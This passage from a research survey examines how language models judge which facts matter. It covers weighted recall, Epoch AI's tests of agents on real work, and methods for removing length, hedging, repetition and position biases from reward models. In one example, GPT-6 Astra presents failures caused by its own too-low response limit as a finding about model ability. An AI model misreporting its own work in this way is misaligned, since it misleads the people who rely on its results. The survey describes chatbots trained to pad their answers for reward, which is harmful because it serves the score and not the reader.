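where α and β set the influence of each rating. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts. In an invented example with α = β = 1, the bridge report yields three facts:

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girder crack has reached 11 millimetres | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
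| The drains are blocked | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| The paint is flaking | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |

A summary that mentions the drains and the paint has an ordinary recall of 67% but a weighted recall of 38%. One that mentions only the crack has an ordinary recall of 33% and a weighted recall of 62%. The weights reverse the ranking of the two summaries, provided the judge model rated the crack correctly.

Jafari and colleagues tested six older or small models, including Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on biographies and two collections of questions that call for long answers. They first counted all facts equally and concluded that models do much better on precision than on recall. Their figures support this on biographies, where precision ranged from 6% to 14% and recall from 3% to 11%, and on LongForm, a collection of varied writing prompts, where precision ranged from 20% to 33% and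 recall from 4% to 9%. But on LongFact, which has questions on 38 topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

The retrieved documents neither supported nor contradicted the largest group of claims, so the low precision does not mean that most of the claims were false. The scores depend on the search as well as on the answers.

Longer answers also have an advantage on recall. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every reference fact and had the highest recall (44.4%) but the lowest precision (28.6%). GPT-4o-mini made 5.2 claims per reference fact and had nearly the same recall (42.6%) and the highest precision. A fixed word limit would remove the advantage of length and test more clearly what each model selects.

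Jafari and colleagues found that models covered the few facts ranked most important more reliably than the full set. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the models judged importance. The central facts about a person, such as an occupation, also tend to appear most often in training text, so a model might include them because they are easy to recall.

Jafari and colleagues also compared rankings based on relevance, salience and both together. When only the top fact counted, salience alone gave about the same recall as the combined score, while relevance alone often gave lower recall. With the full set of facts, relevance mattered more. They cite the combined score's steadier recall as a reason to use it. However, recall here measures how well a ranking agrees with what the models already include. Testing whether the ranking agrees with what readers need would require comparing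 it with readers' own judgments or decisions.

### Finding the main result in open-ended work

All of these tests give the model a question, and most also define the facts the answer should contain. Part of research is noticing which result matters before anyone asks about it. In November 2026, Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of the six met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

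An earlier round in October used eleven tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and experiment design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each of six models received roughly the background information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and fell short on tasks that required broader judgment, such as interpreting results.

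Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. This average is only a rough measure of how well they judge importance, because a model can meet the easier criteria and still miss the main result.

Two examples from that round are more informative. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities, when its own setup had caused them. In a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 produced a chart crowded with information, although it had seen many examples of Epoch's style. A human designer with the same task made a simple one.

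In both examples, the model had to choose what to include under realistic conditions, with no question pointing to the right fact and no word limit forcing a choice. The examples don't show why the models failed. GPT-6 Astra may have given the 22% figure too much weight because it was large and surprising, or it may not have understood why the runs failed. Fable 5.1 may have misjudged what readers needed, or it may have judged that correctly but designed the chart badly. There were also few October tasks, with one attempt at each, so a single failure is weak evidence of how often a model makes the same mistake.

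A factorial version of the pilot experiment could separate some of these explanations. Each model would receive finished results in which 22% of the runs had failed, and a log giving the cause. In half of the versions, the failed runs would have hit the response limit, and in the other half they would have finished within the limit but given wrong answers. The entry giving the cause would appear either at the top or in the middle of the log. A model that presented the 22% as a finding about ability in all four versions would be ignoring the cause. If it made this mistake only when the entry about the response limit was in the middle, the problem would be the entry's position.

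## Training models to weigh content

A factorial test can show that a surface cue affects a model's judgment, but removing that effect requires further training or a change to the model's internals. Researchers have used these methods to reduce the effects of length, repetition and position, in one case by more than three quarters. Removing a cue's effect does not ensure that the model will judge by content instead. When researchers removed one older reward model's preference for length, it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones no more often than chance. Most of this evidence concerns preferences between answers, but the work on repetition concerns belief, and the work on position concerns selecting evidence and finding a document.

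### How a slight preference becomes a rule

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label for the better one. The model gives every answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores to make the labels as probable as possible under the formula

P(A preferred to B) = logistic[ r(A) − r(B) ]

The formula does not distinguish content from presentation, so any feature that predicts the labels improves the fit. Suppose the longer answer wins in 63% of pairs, and the model can detect only length. The best fit scores the longer answer higher by log(0.63 / 0.37) = 0.53. This lead is small, but it applies to every pair. When developers train a chatbot to earn high scores, extra length raises the score on every prompt, including those where people would have preferred a short answer.

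Assertive wording can influence preference labels in the same way. An annotator who can't check whether either of two answers is correct may pick the one that sounds surer, and the label doesn't include the reason for the choice.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of this training came down to length. They used three collections of preferences: human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on a site for technical questions (Stack), and machine-generated preferences in dialogues (RLCD). With each, they trained a reward model and then a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. In a second version, they replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. The win rates are against the model before this training, with OpenAI models as judges:

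| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |

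Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain in reward was not due to length by comparing answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, these answers showed almost no gain.

Even if the judges favoured longer answers, that does not fully explain the last row. The longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48%, 57% and 52% of comparisons in the three collections, so training on the length formula must have changed more than length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a standard penalty for moving too far from the original model prevented repetitive padding, so the model lengthened its answers with fuller description instead.

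The researchers also tried to correct the preference data. One method deleted pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. Another added mismatched pairs, in which a rejected answer to the right question beat a preferred answer to some other question. The table shows how often each reward model predicted the preferred answer, with the correlation between its scores and length in brackets:

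| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% (0.72) | 70.0% (0.55) | 80.0% (0.67) |
| Balanced for length | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
| With mismatched pairs | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80.0% (0.43) |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length, but also nearly all of the model's ability to predict preferences. Some of that loss may come from having fewer training pairs. The mismatched pairs reduced the correlation without lowering accuracy, perhaps because they trained the model to assess whether an answer fits its question.

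Balancing failed to remove the correlation on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs, and that their strongest predictions, right or wrong, usually favoured the longer answer. A few easy pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one may therefore be enough to teach the models to rely on length. Where balancing worked, it could improve the final model. On Stack, it produced answers that averaged 148 tokens and beat those from standard training 57% of the time.

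### Newer reward models can penalise length

Developers have since curated their preference data to discourage padding, and some have overshot. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can grow longer and stay correct. For each problem they had Llama-3.1-8B write a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length and a long version of the correct one. The averages were 171, 184 and 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, in per cent, before and after the researchers removed a length signal from the model:

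| Reward model | Before: correct answer of ordinary length | Before: long correct answer | After: ordinary length | After: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

Before the removal, the old DeBERTa model had the familiar verbosity bias. It could not tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it usually chose correctly when the correct one was much longer. The four newer models had the opposite bias and lost 7 to 25 points when the correct solution was long. The extra steps in the long versions may contain mistakes, so part of this penalty could be a response to content.

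The direction of the relationship between length and score also depends on the test. On RewardBench2, a collection of answers to many kinds of prompt, Skywork-Llama-8B tended to score longer answers higher (correlation 0.27). The longer answers may simply be better, since RewardBench2, unlike the mathematics test, does not hold correctness fixed.

### Removing a direction from the representation

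A reward model converts a question and answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes the score from that list. Fein and colleagues averaged the representations of the long correct solutions and of the ordinary ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction p that separates long solutions from short ones. They then removed the part of each representation h that lies along p:

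h′ = h − α · (p · h) · p

With α = 1, the removal is complete. Suppose, for illustration, that a representation has only two numbers. The first rises with length, the second rises with correctness, and the score is the second minus half the first:

| Solution | Representation | Score | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | (0, 2) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Short, incorrect | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
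| Long, correct | (3, 2) | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The long correct solution initially ranks below the incorrect one. The direction between the long and short correct solutions is (1, 0), so removing it sets the first number to zero, and both correct solutions then rank above the incorrect one.

In the four newer models, removal shrank the penalty on long solutions to between 3 and 6 points, though the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. These models could already recognise many correct solutions, but the penalty had hidden some of that ability. DeBERTa lacked that ability. After removal, it treated long and short solutions alike but was right slightly less than half the time.

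The method worked in some tests on other material. On RewardBench2, it lowered the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length from 0.61 to 0.07, while the five models' average accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Its practical benefit was small, however. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to each new mathematics problem, removing the direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

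Removing a direction for hedging gave a clearer gain. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer had lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average, which resembles the penalty that many judge models apply to hedges. The removal nearly eliminated this loss. It also made Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for direct answers depend on whether the model could identify the correct answer. On MMLU exam questions, the model had preferred the direct form of the correct answer to the hedged form at least 98% of the time in both cases. After the removal, it preferred the direct form on 65% of the questions it got right and 34% of those it got wrong.

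A direction can carry useful information along with the cue. In another test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer and checked whether a reward model preferred higher confidence on questions it got right. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation was 0.35 and stayed there when they removed half of the confidence signal, but it fell to 0.13 when they removed all of it. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the whole signal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. Researchers therefore need to tune how much of the signal they remove for each model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) similarly sets the number of neurons to alter separately for each of five biases.

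When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model could otherwise answer, the model agreed 24% to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues could not use the same treatment to reduce this agreement without losing something useful, such as agreement with users who were right. A user's suggestion is sometimes good evidence, so no single direction separates the cue from the content.

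### Training a model to discount copies

For repetition, training can compare a model's answers with and without a copy of the same text. Schuster and colleagues, whose experiments showed that a second copy of a table could outweigh a government source, used this approach after a warning in the prompt had proved too weak. They kept a frozen version of Gemma-3-4B as a teacher and fine-tuned another version, the student, with the loss

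loss = 0.2 · KL(teacher, no copy ‖ student, no copy) + 0.8 · KL(teacher, no copy ‖ student, with copy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between two models' probabilities for answers A and B. The first term keeps the student close to the original model when nothing is repeated. The second trains the student to give the same probabilities when a table appears twice.

For example, suppose the teacher gives answer A a probability of 62%. The student gives it 60% without the copy, but only 35% when the table for B is repeated. The divergences are 0.001 and 0.15, so the loss is about 0.12, almost all of it due to the copy.

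The training set had 1,500 conflicts about 12 invented entities, with newspapers and private individuals as sources. The test used 361 other entities, with government agencies and social media accounts. These are the averages of seven training runs, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Shift from repetition, before | After | Preference for government without repetition, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
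| Government against no source | 45.9 | 9.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

In the first comparison, the repetition effect fell by 79%, and the student model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The improvement carried over to kinds of source absent from training, so the model had learned more than a rule about newspapers. But the figures reflect both the fine-tuning and a prompt to consider credibility, so they don't show the effect of fine-tuning alone.

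The target in this loss is the model's own earlier judgment, so if the teacher trusts the wrong source, the student learns to trust it too, and to keep doing so when the text is repeated. Schuster and colleagues deliberately do not say which sources a model should trust. They also point out that, with exact copies, deleting duplicate tables would have worked as well.

The training data also lacked cases where a second report adds evidence. A student could reach a low loss by ignoring all agreement between tables, even when two engineers had measured the same crack independently. To prevent this, a developer could add examples with an independent second measurement and calculate the target from Bayes' rule instead of taking it from the teacher.

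### Counterfactual pairs in preference data

Counterfactual pairs can train a reward model as well as test it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). GPT-4o rewrote each answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewritten versions cancels side effects of the rewriting, which would otherwise look like effects of the feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

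The reward models disagreed with the majority of these people in 39.4% of cases. The preference data help explain why. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices in the test pairs but at −0.12 with people's. The models had turned a slight tendency in the labels into a strong one, as in the example with a 63% preference for length.

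Bharadwaj and colleagues then added corrective pairs to the training data, made by taking pairs in which neither answer had the feature, having GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and keeping the original label. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before the correction, the models had favored lists about as much as people did and agreement with the user somewhat less, so the extra pairs made them favor both too little.

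The design makes this overcorrection likely because the feature always appears in the worse answer. The model can therefore lower its loss by penalising the feature wherever it occurs, instead of learning to ignore it. Such a reward model would mark down a numbered list of repairs even if a list were the clearest way to present them.

Tie labels avoid the problem. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe a method called Crome that trains on two kinds of added pair. In the first kind, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. In the second kind, two answers appear with an unrelated question and the label "tie". With Δ for the difference between two scores, the losses are

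preference pair: −log logistic(Δ)

tie pair: −½ · [ log logistic(Δ) + log logistic(−Δ) ]

For a preference pair, scoring the better answer 2 points higher lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.13. For a tie, the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and a 2-point gap raises it to 1.13. The preference pairs therefore train the model to respond to content, and the ties discourage it from responding to surface cues.

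Training on tied pairs of answers doesn't require anyone to list the surface cues in advance. Two answers about bridge repairs may differ in length, tone and layout, but neither helps someone who asked for a soup recipe, so none of those differences should affect their scores. The same pair can have a different label under a different question, which also teaches the model that quality depends on the question.

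With Gemma-2-9B as the base, Crome averaged 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier test of reward models, compared with 82.5% for an earlier method of adding data and 81.2% for ordinary training. Crome also did better than both on 21 of 23 kinds of change that should not alter a verdict, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Versions with ties did better than a version with only the preference pairs. But when the reward model scored each answer separately, Crome was 3.3 points below the earlier method on the harder chat questions.

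Srivastava and colleagues use a language model, Gemini, to list the qualities in their rubrics. If Gemini omits a quality that matters, the model being trained won't learn it from any of the pairs. The tied pairs use unrelated questions, which make both answers equally useless, so a model can't learn from these pairs how to choose between two relevant facts.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the two kinds of information inside the reward model. The model's scores for preferred solutions to mathematics problems hardly changed with length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. As with any invariance test, this result means little unless the model also ranks solutions correctly.

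### Shuffled sections

Position bias arises when a model reads its input, before there is a finished answer for a reward model to score. In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization*, Wright, Mujahid and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this bias by training models to quote evidence from long documents. They generated 2,352 synthetic documents in separate sections, with questions, summaries and supporting passages. They trained one copy of each of five open models on the sections in their natural order and a second copy on shuffled sections.

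Before training, the models took most of their evidence from certain parts of the input and neglected the middle. The reference summaries drew evenly on the whole document in three of the four test collections, and more on the end in the fourth, which contained legal rulings. Training in the natural order made the models quote more but did little to spread the quotations across the input. Shuffling spread them more evenly in some models, especially the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

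The cost was in the quality of the evidence. The table compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The second row uses a score from 0 to 100 for how well quotations supported the sentences that cited them, and the third a score from 1 to 5 for the whole summary. Both rows come from a collection of science fiction stories, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| | No extra training | Natural order | Shuffled sections |
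|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations that matched the source exactly | 43.9% | 78.4% | 54.5% |
| Relevance of evidence | 17.2 | 35.2 | 29.4 |
| Relevance of summary | 4.55 | 4.63 | 4.59 |

Shuffled training still improved on no training, but less than training in the natural order did. Shuffling may have made the documents harder to follow, since later sections refer to earlier ones. Mixtral was an exception, with more relevant evidence after shuffled training than after natural-order training on three of the four collections.

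A model that followed content would quote the end of the legal rulings more often, so an even spread is not always right either. Shuffling chapters in training could make a model as likely to quote page 19 of the bridge report as page 1, but it would not teach the model to choose the crack over the lamp posts on the same page.

### Correcting attention scores

Correction can also happen while a model is running. Attention calibration estimates how much attention each position receives regardless of content, then adjusts for it. *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this as a way to rank documents. FARS, an automated research system, ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper.

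The test gave a model about 28,000 tokens of documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question. Attention sorting measures how much attention each document receives as the model begins its answer, moves the documents with the most attention to the end, and can repeat the process. The correction is

corrected score = attention to the document − typical attention at its position

or, in another version, the first quantity divided by the second. The typical attention comes from the documents that received the least, because nearly all of those are irrelevant. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

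| Method | Llama-2-7B-32K | YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64K |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One sort | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One sort with correction | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five sorts without correction | 95.5 | 70.7 |

The correction made no difference to the first model, which already moved the right document almost to the end in a single sort. For the second model, which strongly favoured recent text, the correction closed 37% of the gap between one sort and five. That figure may overstate the benefit, because Tang and colleagues chose the settings on the same questions they used for the results.

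This result weakly supports the idea that removing a cue does not supply a standard of importance. The question already fixed what mattered, and repeated sorting, the better method, did not add a standard either because it also relied on attention alone. The correction may have removed the position bias imperfectly, or moving the documents may have helped the model in some other way. The experiment also covered only two old models and one set of questions. DeBERTa is a better test because removing its preference for length equalised its results on long and short solutions but left it guessing.

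### Where a standard can come from

Training can reward content directly, but a measure of content can have shortcuts of its own. In *RLearner-LLM*, Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain the answers to exam questions in biology, medicine and law. They measured entailment, the probability that an explanation logically implies the correct answer. When this was the only reward, the models produced short, repetitive text, since a sentence that restates the answer also implies it. A judge model's preferences were also an unreliable measure of content. GPT-4o-mini preferred a wordy model without this training to the more concise trained one in 69% of comparisons.

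Bao and colleagues therefore averaged entailment with another model's rating of the explanation. Training on the combined score, or a variant of it, raised entailment in 11 of 15 combinations of model and subject. Entailment rose from 0.06 to 0.32 for Llama-2-13B in one biology course. Neither part of the score measures importance, so an explanation can imply the right answer and read well but omit the step a student most needs.

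Another approach trains models on choices made by experts or their institutions, as *OmitEHR* does with clinicians' summaries. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations as feedback from the scientific community to train a judge model that predicts which research is likely to have more impact. The judge's predictions generalized to later years and to fields outside its training. Its advantage also remained when the papers being compared were matched by author and institutional background, publication date and topic. This matching matters because a famous laboratory can attract citations for reasons other than the content of its work.

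*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) trains models on editors' and reviewers' past decisions about what to pursue. Fine-tuning directly on these decisions worked better than using reinforcement learning to train the model to reason before judging. The paper argues that experts cannot put all of their standards into instructions, so a model may learn more from their decisions than from their explanations. If so, a rubric will miss part of what experts know, but people can check and correct it line by line, which they cannot do with a large set of past decisions.

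Both projects concern the promise of whole pieces of research. Judging which fact in a report matters to a particular reader is a different task. Citations are also a cue similar to repetition, in that a paper can gain them because earlier authors cited it. A model trained on editors' decisions would learn their habits, such as rejecting important work because it is unfashionable.

For the bridge report, training data would have to vary the content, the reader and the cues separately. A developer could use pairs of summaries like these:

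| Reader | First summary | Second summary | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official deciding on lorries | Reports the crack | Reports the paint | First is better |
| Contractor pricing the paintwork | Reports the crack | Reports the paint | Second is better |
| Official deciding on lorries | Crack in the first sentence | Crack in the last sentence | Tie |
| Official deciding on lorries | Reports the crack | Reports the crack, with padding | Tie |

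The first two rows change only the reader, and the last two train the model to ignore position and length. Someone who values brevity could reasonably prefer the summary without padding, so the instructions to the labellers need to specify how to judge such cases.

When experts disagree, the label can record how they split. If a share q of them prefers the first summary, the loss becomes

−[ q · log logistic(Δ) + (1 − q) · log logistic(−Δ) ]

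The value of q is 1 for a clear preference and ½ for a tie. If three of five engineers choose the first summary, q is 0.6 and the best lead is log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, so the model learns that the choice is close. This method works only when the engineers have the same reader in mind. If some are thinking of the official and others of the contractor, the developer should write a separate pair for each reader.
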